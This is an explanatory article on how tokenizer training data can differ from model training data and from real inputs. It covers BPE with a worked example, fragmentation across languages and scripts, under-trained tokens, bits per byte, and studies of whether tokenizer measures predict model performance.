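# How a Mismatch Between Tokenizer Training Data and Later Inputs Changes Language Model Behaviour

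## How a tokenizer is built and where its data can differ from its inputs

Given the start of a passage, a language model computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities. In nearly all current models, these pieces are tokens, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it and joins the model's output tokens back into text.

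To build a tokenizer, developers run an algorithm that finds the frequent strings in a sample of text, and they store those strings as a fixed list, the vocabulary. They then train the model, usually on far more text, and release it to users, who can type anything. These three bodies of text need not be similar. Where they differ, the tokenizer may split a string that users often type into many short pieces, or it may pass the model a token that hardly ever occurred in training. Both effects are easy to show in principle, but their damage is harder to measure, mainly because the strings a tokenizer handles badly tend to be strings the model had little chance to learn anyway.

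### Tokens, embeddings and bytes

Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a row of numbers in a table. The model receives only this row, called the token's embedding, and not the token's spelling. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with the word "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" is a single token, the model has to learn a separate embedding that represents both the animal and the plural.

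The rows typically start out as random numbers. Whenever a token occurs in a training text, the training procedure adjusts its row slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A row whose token never occurs gets no such adjustment. The table in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each, or about 1.27 billion numbers, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Of those rows, 243 are padding that no text can select.

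Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic one, three for most Chinese characters and four for most emoji. Many tokenizers include all 256 single bytes in the vocabulary so that they can represent any text. For example, the rare Chinese character 冢 ("burial mound") has no token of its own in Qwen3.8, so the tokenizer uses the bytes that encode it instead.

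### Pre-tokenization and byte-pair encoding

Before any learning takes place, most tokenizers apply pre-tokenization, which uses fixed, hand-written rules to split text at spaces, around punctuation and inside long numbers. No token may cross these boundaries. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that "New York" therefore cannot become a single token in most tokenizers, however common it is. The rules differ between models, so some split "1337" into "133" and "7", while others split it into four digits.

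Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle names or long German compounds outside the list. BPE starts with every word split into single units (characters in the 2015 version, bytes in most current ones). It counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and records the join as a merge rule. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen beforehand.

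### A worked example

An example corpus has 16 words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Sennrich and colleagues use the same corpus with an end-of-word symbol, omitted here to simplify the arithmetic. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters d, e, i, l, n, o, r, s, t and w, and the corpus is 79 letters long.

In the first count, "e" followed by "s" and "s" followed by "t" each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". When pairs tie, the algorithm merges the one that occurs first in the corpus, so the first merge produces "es".

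| Step | Merge rule | Count | Tied with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s → es | 9 | s + t | n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t → est | 9 | none | n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o → lo | 7 | o + w | lo w, lo w e r |
| 4 | lo + w → low | 7 | none | low, low e r |
| 5 | n + e → ne | 6 | e + w, w + est | ne w est |
| 6 | ne + w → new | 6 | w + est | new est |
| 7 | new + est → newest | 6 | none | newest |

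The order of merges affects which tokens form. At the start, "w" was followed by "e" eight times, more often than "l" was followed by "o", yet "we" never becomes a token. The first merge joined the second "e" in all six copies of "newest" to the "s" after it, leaving only two occurrences of "w" followed by "e".

Suppose the developers stop here. The vocabulary now has 17 tokens, and the corpus has shrunk from 79 tokens to 29. To encode new text, the tokenizer spells it out in letters and applies the seven merge rules in the order in which it learned them:

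- "newest" becomes 1 token.
- "lowest" becomes 2 tokens, low + est.
- "newer" becomes 3 tokens, new + e + r.
- "wider" becomes 5 tokens, w + i + d + e + r, because no rule applies to it.

The method is meant to handle words like "lowest", which does not occur in the corpus but which the tokenizer still splits into two sensible parts. The tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, and this segmentation is the text's canonical tokenization. Other token sequences can spell the same word (new + est also gives "newest"), but the tokenizer never produces them.

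When the finished tokenizer in this example segments its own corpus, it uses only eight of its 17 tokens: low, newest, est, e, r, w, i and d. The tokens es, lo, ne and new were merged into longer tokens and remain in the vocabulary unused. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in real data, where every "safeguar" had merged into "safeguard". They found no such symbols in their test text and were not concerned. But later input can contain these tokens. The word "newer", for example, is segmented using "new", which occurs nowhere in the segmented corpus, so a model trained on exactly these 16 words would have an untrained embedding for it.

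### Three bodies of text

The **tokenizer corpus** is the text from which BPE learns its merge rules. The **model corpus** is the text used to train the language model. The **inference inputs** are the text the trained model receives in use, such as questions, documents, program code and web pages.

Tokenizer corpora are small compared with the corpora used to train models, and developers set the mix of text by hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a tokenizer corpus of about 25.2 GB. It contains 9.9 GB of English, 5.9 GB of Arabic, and 4.2 GB of program code and other structured text, with 16 other languages making up the rest. The team included so much Arabic to cover the language better than general-purpose tokenizers do. They also raised the share of Python and JSON after finding that their first tokenizer encoded such text less efficiently than competing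 tokenizers did. By comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite.

A language's share of the tokenizer corpus can therefore differ from its share of the model corpus. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) tracks the two shares separately and notes that they may differ in practical model development. The gap is often wider still because developers reuse someone else's tokenizer. Meta's OPT models, for instance, reused the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2, as Altıntaş and colleagues note, so their tokenizer corpus was text that another company had collected years earlier for another purpose.

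Companies seldom publish their tokenizer corpora. Outsiders cannot read the text itself, but they can estimate the mixture of data in it from the tokenizer's merge rules. In the toy example, "es" was merged first, so no pair in the corpus was more frequent. Hayase and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to commercial tokenizers. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) uses their estimates, which are based on each tokenizer's first 30,000 merges, to rebuild similar language mixtures.

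### Fragmentation

A road-building firm might use a model with the seven-rule tokenizer. "Wider" appears on every page of the firm's documents, and the tokenizer splits it into five tokens each time. The merge rules are frozen, so the split stays the same however often the word appears. This is an example of fragmentation, where a string is common in the inference inputs but was rare in the tokenizer corpus, so no long token covers it.

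The input gets longer, so it takes more computation and uses up more of the limited length of text that a model can handle at once. The effect on quality is less certain. The model has to put the meaning of "wider" together from five rows, each of which is also used in many other words. Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case of this sharing in Qwen3.8, where a script that the vocabulary barely covers depends on a small set of byte embeddings that are also used for rare Chinese characters, emoji and remnants of old symbol fonts.

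A model can still learn a word that the tokenizer splits into many tokens, however. If "wider" occurs thousands of times in the model corpus, the model can learn the five-token sequence as a pattern, much as a reader learns a word from its letters. How well models do this has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be inferred from the segmentation alone.

### Under-trained tokens

Suppose that the tokenizer stays the same but the model trains on different text, in which "low", "lower" and "widest" are common and "newest" never occurs. The vocabulary still has an entry for "newest", with its own row in the embedding table, but no training text selects that row. When a user types "newest", the tokenizer produces the single token, and the model receives an embedding close to random numbers. The model might have handled the word as separate letters, or with "est" as a separate token at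 the end, but the canonical tokenization is the single token.

An under-trained token is one that is frequent in the tokenizer corpus but rare or absent in the model corpus. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), whose title alludes to the best-known case, the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", traces the problem to the separation between building the tokenizer and training the model. According to the paper, if a model has separate tables for input and output, the token's row in the input table stays at its starting value, or drifts towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters.

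Zhang and colleagues observed this in a case where the answer was known in advance. Thirteen of the 256 byte values can never occur in valid UTF-8, so no properly encoded text can train their tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rows for these 13 bytes have a norm (vector length) of about 0.23, nearly the same as the padding rows, while the median for ordinary tokens is 0.93. The same 13 bytes stood out in all four models they examined. These tokens are harmless because no valid text contains them, but tokens that are trained just as little cause problems when people can type them.

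A token can also appear in the model's training data, but only rarely. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) suggests that when a tokenizer reserves many entries for languages with little training text, the embeddings for those entries may receive few updates. Meister offers this as an untested explanation for a disappointing result, but it follows directly from how embeddings learn. Adding longer tokens for a neglected language, the obvious way to reduce fragmentation, can therefore produce under-trained tokens unless the model's corpus gains enough text in that language.

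Training the tokenizer and the model on matching data avoids most of this. Land and Bartolo found very few under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, and considerably more in models that used an existing tokenizer but trained on other text. They recommend training the tokenizer on data that represents the model's training data, and preprocessing both datasets and the inference inputs in the same way. Even when the data match, BPE still creates leftover fragments like "new" in the toy example.

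### Fertility and bits per byte

The simplest measure of fragmentation is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

On its own corpus the toy tokenizer has a fertility of 29 ÷ 16, or about 1.8. On the four test words it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.75. Fertility takes seconds to compute because it needs only a tokenizer and some text. But Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so somebody has to decide what counts as a word. Fertility also does not detect under-trained tokens, since "newest" scores a perfect 1.0 whether its embedding is well trained or random.

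To find out how well a model predicts text, researchers use its loss: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing tokenizers, because a longer token carries more text and is harder to guess. Bits per byte (BPB) divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. With the loss per token in nats (units of the natural logarithm), *The Pile* (2021) gives the formula as

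BPB = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2)

Lower bits per byte (BPB) is better. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on the Pile, so a loss of 2.5 nats per token would be about 1.06 BPB.

Two vocabulary sizes from *Parameter Golf* (2026), an account of a contest for very small models, show why the division matters. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, each token covers about 2.4 bytes on average, and with 8,192 it covers about 3.7. If two models, one with each vocabulary, reach 1.2 BPB, the first has a loss of 2.88 bits per token and the second 4.44. The second model's loss per token is about 1.5 times as high, although both predict the text equally well.

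*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that BPB is not quite independent of the tokenizer, although many researchers describe it as independent. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of log2 of the vocabulary size, in bits, for each token. Dividing this by the average number of bytes per token gives its BPB. With the contest's figures, that is 10 ÷ 2.4 = 4.2 for the small vocabulary and 13 ÷ 3.7 = 3.5 for the larger one, so the larger vocabulary has an advantage before any training. In the paper's tests on English web text, this advantage was greatest at a vocabulary of around 24,000.

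A lower BPB also does not guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared BPB with task scores for one network that Meister had trained with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation was −0.30 on a set of school mathematics problems and +0.02 on a grammar test. Comparisons between languages need further care because a byte holds a different amount of meaning in each. Meister and colleagues report that the same sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. BPB is still the best common measure for comparing tokenizers on one language, provided that readers do not treat small differences as differences in ability.

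### Rare words and badly cut words

If a model handles "newest" well and "wider" badly, the reason may be that its training data had too few examples of "wider" for it to learn the word. BPE left "wider" in five pieces because the word was rare in the tokenizer corpus, and a string that is rare there is usually rare in the model corpus too, since developers tend to draw both from similar sources. The model might therefore have handled "wider" just as badly if the word had its own token.

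The main obstacle to drawing conclusions about tokenizers is that words with different numbers of tokens also differ in other ways. This affects any study that simply sorts words by their number of tokens and compares scores. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "hello", which has its own token, and "appoggiatura", a musical term that does not. The two words differ in far more than their segmentation. Feeding the same model "hello" in two pieces does not solve the problem, because the model was trained on only the single-token form.

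They get around this problem by using the order in which BPE picks its tokens. Developers stop at an arbitrary round number, say 32,000, and running the algorithm further gives a list of strings that just missed the vocabulary. Strings just above and below the cutoff should be alike in frequency and in most other respects, so a sudden jump there in the probability the model gives them must come from whether they have their own token. The toy corpus is too small for this method, because its seventh merge has a count of six and its eighth would have three, whereas neighbouring merges in a real vocabulary have nearly equal counts. Economists call the method regression discontinuity.

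Lesci and colleagues found the jump for every model size, vocabulary size and tokenizer they tried. In models with under 100 million parameters it reached 2.88 nats, so a string with its own token could get about 17 times the probability it would have had as two tokens. At 850 million parameters the effect was around 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7.

This is good evidence that segmentation matters even when rarity is held nearly constant. However, it covers only strings at the edge of the vocabulary, which would split into two pieces if they had no token of their own. The effect could be larger for a word split into five pieces, but this result doesn't measure that. It is also unclear what happens in much larger models. Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no effect, which fits the smaller jump at 850 million parameters, but they also found that the effect grows during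 training.

### Other differences between models

Other things besides rarity vary along with the tokenizer. Two released models, such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3, also differ in architecture, training text and length of training, so a gap between them is weak evidence about their tokenizers. Researchers who want a clean comparison train their own models and change only the tokenizer, but three problems remain.

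Vocabulary size and pre-tokenization can also affect a model, whatever data the tokenizer was trained on. A larger vocabulary fragments text less, but it adds embedding rows to train and makes the model bigger. Among the models that Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed, parameter counts ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion because of the tokenizer alone. If a model gets worse at arithmetic after a change of tokenizer, the cause may be a new pre-tokenization rule for splitting digits rather than the tokenizer's training data.

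The third is the amount of text a model is trained on. Developers usually fix the length of training in tokens, and a token covers more text under some tokenizers than under others. In the experiments of Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens came to roughly 100 GB of text for a tokenizer that works byte by byte, and to 471 GB for that of Google's Gemma 2. They still kept the token budget fixed, because giving every model the same text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which they judged to be the greater distortion.

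This problem is most serious when studying mismatch itself. Meister and colleagues left languages out of the tokenizer corpus but kept them in the model corpus, which should separate the effect of fragmentation from that of rarity. BPB got worse for every omitted language. But those languages also took more tokens to encode, so within the same budget the models trained on less text in them, typically 82% as much. The languages that lost the most text also tended to have the largest BPB penalties.

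## Counting tokens across languages and domains

The simplest evidence of a mismatch is the number of tokens a tokenizer produces for a given text. Researchers have counted tokens for hundreds of languages. The counts measure exactly how fragmented the text is, and also much of what a user pays. Researchers disagree about whether the counts predict how good the model's answers will be.

### Scripts missing from the tokenizer corpus

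*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, gives the Devanagari letter न (the "n" of Hindi) as an example. UTF-8 encodes this letter as three bytes, which programmers write as E0, A4 and A8. Byte-level BPE starts with one token per byte, so it needs two merge rules to build a token for the letter:

1. E0 + A4. Half of the Devanagari characters begin with these two bytes, so the pair becomes frequent as soon as the corpus contains a fair amount of Hindi.
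2. E0A4 + A8. This pair occurs only in न, and it has to beat pairs from every other language and from program code to get a place in the vocabulary.

If the tokenizer corpus contains almost no Devanagari, the byte pairs in न are never the most frequent, so BPE learns no rules for merging them. The tokenizer then turns every न into three tokens, one per byte. This is the worst case, because BPE joins bytes and never splits them.

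OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* lists token counts in 20 languages for a greeting that begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o", using two tokenizers. GPT-4 used the first, cl100k_base. OpenAI introduced the second, o200k_base, with GPT-4o and kept it for GPT-5. The English version of the greeting is 82 bytes long, and o200k_base splits it into 24 tokens: one for each of 17 words, four for punctuation and three for "-4o".

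The Gujarati version has 69 characters in Gujarati script, at three bytes each, and 22 others, at one byte each, which makes 229 bytes. A tokenizer with no merges would therefore produce 229 tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer produces 145, and the newer tokenizer produces 33. The figure of 145 equals two tokens for each Gujarati character plus seven for the punctuation and "-4o", which suggests that GPT-4's tokenizer had learned to join the first two bytes of a character but not the third.

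Some current tokenizers are close to the worst case of one byte per token. Zhang and colleagues compared three tokenizers on Khmer text, where tokens averaged 2.96, 1.51 and 1.05 bytes. With the third tokenizer, 96% of the Khmer tokens were single bytes, each only part of a character. For Amharic, the averages were 1.90, 1.13 and 1.12 bytes.

Some designs rule out the intermediate stage that GPT-4's tokenizer reached with Gujarati. In what *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) calls byte-fallback tokenizers, a token must consist of whole characters unless it is a single byte. A character that no token covers therefore takes as many tokens as it has bytes. Gemma 3's tokenizer, for example, uses three tokens for the "multiocular o", a letter that occurs in a single 15th-century manuscript. This matters little for such a rare letter, but the same rule applies to scripts in current use that the vocabulary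 leaves out.

### Audits on translated text

To compare languages fairly, auditors count tokens in the same sentences, professionally translated into many languages. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that GPT-4's tokenizer used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. Across tokenizers and languages, the gap reached a factor of about 15. Ahia and colleagues (2023) calculated what such gaps cost customers who pay by the token. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) summarizes their result as a tenfold variation in the price of equivalent content.

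Tokenizers have improved since, though not for everyone. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran 11 tokenizers on 19 African languages, and every language took more tokens per word than English with every tokenizer. These are some of the results for o200k_base:

| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Relative to English | Words in a 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
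| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 | 77,821 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 | 1.85 | 56,680 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 2.26 | 46,565 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,272 |
| Bambara | Latin | 2.41 | 1.98 | 53,033 |
| Bambara | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 11,781 |

The two rows for Bambara, a language of Mali, are the most informative because they have the same content and differ only in script. Changing the script raises the number of tokens per word by a factor of four and a half.

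Somide reads the fourth column as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, which is not quite right. It would be right if both translations had the same number of words. But Amharic and Zulu often pack into one word what English spreads over several, so their real cost ratios must be lower than the table suggests. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) uses a better measure, the parity ratio:

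parity = tokens for all sentences in the language ÷ tokens for the same sentences in English

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 4.78 | 5.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 4.43 | 4.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Mistral Nemo | 131,072 | 1.79 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.57 | 1.82 |
| Sarvam-30B | 262,144 | 1.31 | 1.39 |

The paper points out that parity uses each tokenizer's own English token count as the denominator, so a tokenizer that handles English badly looks fairer than it is.

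These ratios hardly depend on the kind of text. Somide repeated the measurement on news and got almost the same ranking of languages, with a correlation of 0.998 over 12 languages. Somide also reports a correlation of 0.9998 with SIB-200, but that collection reuses sentences from the main test set, so the agreement adds little evidence. The kind of text matters more within a language. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found enough variation to reject the common rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word.

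### Effects on price and context length

If every token has the same price, the parity ratio is also the price ratio, and a fixed context window holds 1/parity as much text. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 lessons on debugging Python into several languages for *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the Bengali version took 1.56 times as many tokens as the English one, so a 128,000-token window holds only as much Bengali content as 82,000 tokens would hold in English. With the tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, the ratio was 4.5, and the English equivalent falls to about 28,000 tokens. Output also takes longer, because a model generates one token at a time.

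Somide estimates that a service handling a million queries a month on GPT-5 would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is probably too high because it is based on tokens per word. Differences in suppliers' prices per token can also affect the bill more than the tokenizer does. The same Amharic service would cost $49,500 a year on Gemma 4, which is 27 times less, but using fewer tokens accounts for only a factor of about three.

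Developers cut training text into sequences of fixed length, so a language that needs twice as many tokens fills twice as many sequences and costs roughly twice as much to train on. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, calculate that it costs four times as much, because a model compares every token in a sequence with every other. This would be true if each document went through the model in one piece and these comparisons made up nearly all the work.

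### The amount of tokenizer data

A larger tokenizer corpus might solve the problem. In *How Much is Enough?*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of corpus size by training 396 tokenizers on between 1 GB and 900 GB of mostly English text. They used three algorithms, including BPE, and four vocabulary sizes, and compared each vocabulary with the one the same algorithm learned from the full 900 GB.

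A BPE tokenizer with a vocabulary of 40,960 trained on 1 GB of data shared about 58% of its tokens with one trained on 900 GB. The overlap had passed 90% by 150 to 180 GB. Scores for how well the tokens matched the parts of words, and for how evenly the tokenizer used its vocabulary, levelled off in the same range after improving little.

Reddy and colleagues give two reasons why adding tokenizer training data eventually stops helping much. First, about 20% of the vocabulary covers more than 80% of ordinary text, and even a small sample contains those tokens many times, so extra data mostly changes which rare words get a token. Second, pre-tokenization prevents tokens from crossing word boundaries, so every algorithm ends up giving common words a token each, which leaves little for a larger corpus to improve. However, they did not train any language models, and the plateau may come at a different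 amount of data for languages with longer and more varied words.

The experiment increased the amount of data but kept the mixture the same. This could never help an underrepresented script much, because BPE chooses merges by comparing pair counts with each other. Doubling a corpus without changing its mixture roughly doubles every count, so the merges happen in nearly the same order. Pairs from a script that makes up 0.01% of the text rank below English pairs at 900 GB just as they do at 9 GB. Giving the script more tokens requires a larger share of the corpus or a larger vocabulary.

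A larger vocabulary is the less reliable of the two remedies. In the table for Hindi, Qwen2.5 has a larger vocabulary than Mistral Nemo but needs about two and a half times as many tokens relative to English. Gubler (2026) found the same pattern in *Tokka-Bench*, which compared seven tokenizers on 100 languages. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a vocabulary of about 164,000, used some 42,000 different tokens on a 2 MB sample of Chinese, against 6,500 for GPT-2. But it averaged only 3.19 bytes per token over all languages, while the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 200,000 entries, averaged 4.25. Gemma 3, with 262,000 entries, was only slightly better than gpt-oss, at 4.30.

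### Recovering the mixture from the merge list

The order of merges depends on the training mixture, so an outsider can infer the mixture from the merge order. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this that needs only the tokenizer's merge list and a sample of text for each language or type of data that might be in the corpus.

Suppose a tokenizer corpus contains only English and program code, and *a* is the unknown share of code. Samples of both give the following counts per thousand bytes (the numbers are invented):

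| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 36 | 4 |
| ; + line break | 0 | 25 |
| i + n | 30 | 5 |

The merge list has these three pairs in the order shown. When the tokenizer merged "t" and "h", that pair must have been at least as frequent as the semicolon pair, so 36(1 − *a*) + 4*a* ≥ 25*a*, and *a* is at most 0.63. When it merged the semicolon pair, that pair must have been at least as frequent as "i" and "n", so 25*a* ≥ 30(1 − *a*) + 5*a*, and *a* is at least 0.60. Two merges are enough to place the share of code between 60% and 63%.

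The full method does this for up to 30,000 merges and more than a hundred categories. It applies the merges to the samples one at a time, recounts the pairs after each, and requires that

Σ shareᵢ × countᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ shareᵢ × countᵢ(any other pair)

where the sums run over the categories. The samples are not the real corpus, so some of these inequalities will contradict each other. The method therefore allows each one to fail by some amount and looks for the shares that make the total failure as small as possible. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

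Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. They report the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error (log MSE), so a drop of 1 means a tenfold smaller squared error. For mixtures of ten languages, random guessing scored −1.84 and the method scored −7.66. These scores correspond to typical errors in the estimated language shares of about 12 percentage points for guessing and 0.015 for the method.

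These tests took their reference samples from web pages, the same source as the tokenizer corpus. When Hayase and colleagues used samples from Wikipedia instead, the log MSE rose to −3.53, a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points. This is much better than guessing, but more than a hundred times worse than with web samples. Even within one language, pair frequencies differ between an encyclopedia and the web, and the method wrongly counts some of that difference as a difference in the mixture.

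Nobody outside the company knows the source of the text for a commercial tokenizer, so it is safer to assume the larger error. Large differences between tokenizers are still well beyond that error. Hayase and colleagues estimate that non-English text made up 3.2% of the corpus for the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 39.0% for GPT-4o's. Their estimate of 1.4% for Hindi in GPT-4o's corpus is no larger than the likely error. They also estimate that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer corpus for Meta's first Llama model, although Meta reported 4.5% for the model corpus. If the estimate is correct, the tokenizer and the model clearly learned from different text, but sources within one language are the hardest for the method to tell apart.

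The estimates help explain the audit results. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI raised the non-English share of the tokenizer's training data about twelvefold and doubled the vocabulary, and the parity ratio for Hindi fell from 4.78 to 1.57. The gains were uneven. Microsoft found that the average token count for Malayalam texts fell from 4,775 to 957, while the count for Manipuri did not improve.

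For Llama 3, Meta took the 100,000 merges of the GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. According to Hayase and colleagues, it learned the added merges from text that was 48.5% non-English. Yet Somide measured the same ratio for Amharic, 9.68, with Llama 3.1's tokenizer as with GPT-4's, so the added merges evidently went to other languages. Llama 4, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 and broader data, lowered the ratio to 3.05.

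### Token counts and test scores across languages

Lundin and colleagues tested whether models do worse in the languages that their tokenizers fragment more. They used AfriMMLU, a human-translated multiple-choice test in 16 African languages that covers subjects such as geography and economics. For each combination of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a line relating accuracy to tokens per word. All 50 lines sloped downwards. Twenty-four slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for multiple tests. Among those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word.

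Somide looked for the same relationship in GPT-4o and found none. Over 15 languages and three tests, the correlation between the token ratio and average accuracy was 0.04. GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, which has a ratio of 7.36, but only 37% in Wolof, which uses Latin script and has a ratio of 1.52.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Lundin and colleagues' data, all five slopes for GPT-4o were negative, but only one was significant, and it lost significance after the correction. The fifty downward slopes are also weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because they all come from the same few languages. Somide could easily have missed a moderate effect, since a correlation over 15 languages has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant.

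Rarity confounds both studies, because a language that gets few merges usually also has little text for the model to learn from. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes. Somide suggests that the amount of training text explains the scores, with Amharic better represented than Wolof, but did not measure that amount.

### TokEval against a larger comparison

Training models that differ only in their tokenizers removes this problem. For *TokEval*, Meister trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizers, 44 of them custom-made with about 128,000 entries each. Meister then checked whether 14 measures computed without the model ranked the tokenizers in the same order as the models' results did. The main analysis used 29 of the tokenizers to keep near-duplicates from counting twice.

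The best predictor was Rényi efficiency, which measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. If *p* is the share of each token in a text and *V* the size of the vocabulary,

Rényi efficiency = −log2(Σ *p*²) ÷ log2 *V*

The efficiency equals 1 if every entry is equally frequent and falls as a few tokens make up more of the text. The seven-rule tokenizer from the worked example splits its corpus into 29 tokens: "low" seven times, "newest" six times, "est", "w", "i" and "d" three times each, and "e" and "r" twice each. The sum of the squared shares is 129 ÷ 841, or 0.153, so the efficiency is 2.70 ÷ 4.09 = 0.66.

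Over the 31 languages in the models' training data, Rényi efficiency had a rank correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte (BPB), so tokenizers with more even token usage tended to give better predictions. The correlation for fertility was only 0.22, partly because some languages have a much higher BPB than others whatever the tokenizer, which hides the pattern within each language. When Meister compared tokenizers one language at a time, a tokenizer one standard deviation higher in fertility had a BPB about 0.018 higher, the largest difference for any of the nine measures compared.

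The relationship reversed for languages that neither the tokenizer nor the model had seen. Across all 215 test languages, most of them unseen, tokenizers with higher fertility had better (lower) BPB, with a correlation of −0.57, so fragmenting unfamiliar text does not always make predictions worse. Meister's explanation is that a tokenizer with few suitable tokens breaks an unknown language into bytes, and the model then spreads probability over many possible continuations. A broader vocabulary matches the same text to longer tokens from related languages, which leads the model to make confident wrong predictions that raise BPB more. Meister did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits another result, in which cutting the tokenizer's languages from 30 to six improved BPB over the 215 languages by 0.023.

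Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They collected 159 models from three sets: the 14 *TokSuite* models, 45 English-only models from an earlier study, and 100 small models of their own in English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese. Within each set, the models differ mainly in their tokenizers. They compared 29 measures with scores on 48 benchmarks.

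The choice of tokenizer clearly affected scores. Average scores within the *TokSuite* set differed by 4.5 percentage points, and on one benchmark the best and worst models were 46 points apart. But no measure predicted which tokenizer would do well. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, for the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Pairs of measures were hardly better predictors. Nearly every measure had a moderate positive correlation with some task and a moderate negative one with another.

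The main difference between the two studies is in what they tried to predict. Lopardo and colleagues calculated most of the measures with Meister's own software, but they looked mostly at test scores and left prediction loss out of their averages, while Meister's −0.80 is a correlation with BPB. On test scores the two studies largely agree. In Meister's study, Rényi efficiency did not significantly predict accuracy on English grammar, multilingual grammar or programming. For each of those, only one of the 14 measures was significant, and it was a different one each time.

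The range of models matters too. Meister held the architecture, the model's training text and (almost) the vocabulary size constant, so little besides the tokenizer's design could affect the result. Lopardo and colleagues pooled models with 130 million to over 2 billion parameters and vocabularies of 259 to about 250,000 entries. Many of the smaller models scored near chance, which weakens any correlation, although leaving out the affected tasks did not change the overall result.

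Pooling also exposes patterns that hold in only one set of models. Lopardo and colleagues' new measure, which scores how well tokens match natural units of language, had a correlation of −0.85 with English performance among the *TokSuite* models. They had expected a positive correlation, and they did not find the relationship in their own set of models. With 29 measures and 14 models, a few strong correlations will occur by chance. Meister's result is based on more tokenizers, but it also comes from a single set of models, and nobody has yet shown that it holds in another.

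Even within that set, the measures can't identify the best tokenizer. Retraining the same model with a different random seed typically changed its BPB by about 0.001, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring tokenizers near the top of the ranking. Meister also used the measures to predict how a model with Llama 3's tokenizer would do on held-out text similar to its training data. Its predicted rank was first among 40 tokenizers, but its actual rank was 21st. Meister recommends using such measures to discard clearly unsuitable tokenizers, then training models to choose among the rest.

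## Strings that models mishandle: from single reports to tests of whole vocabularies

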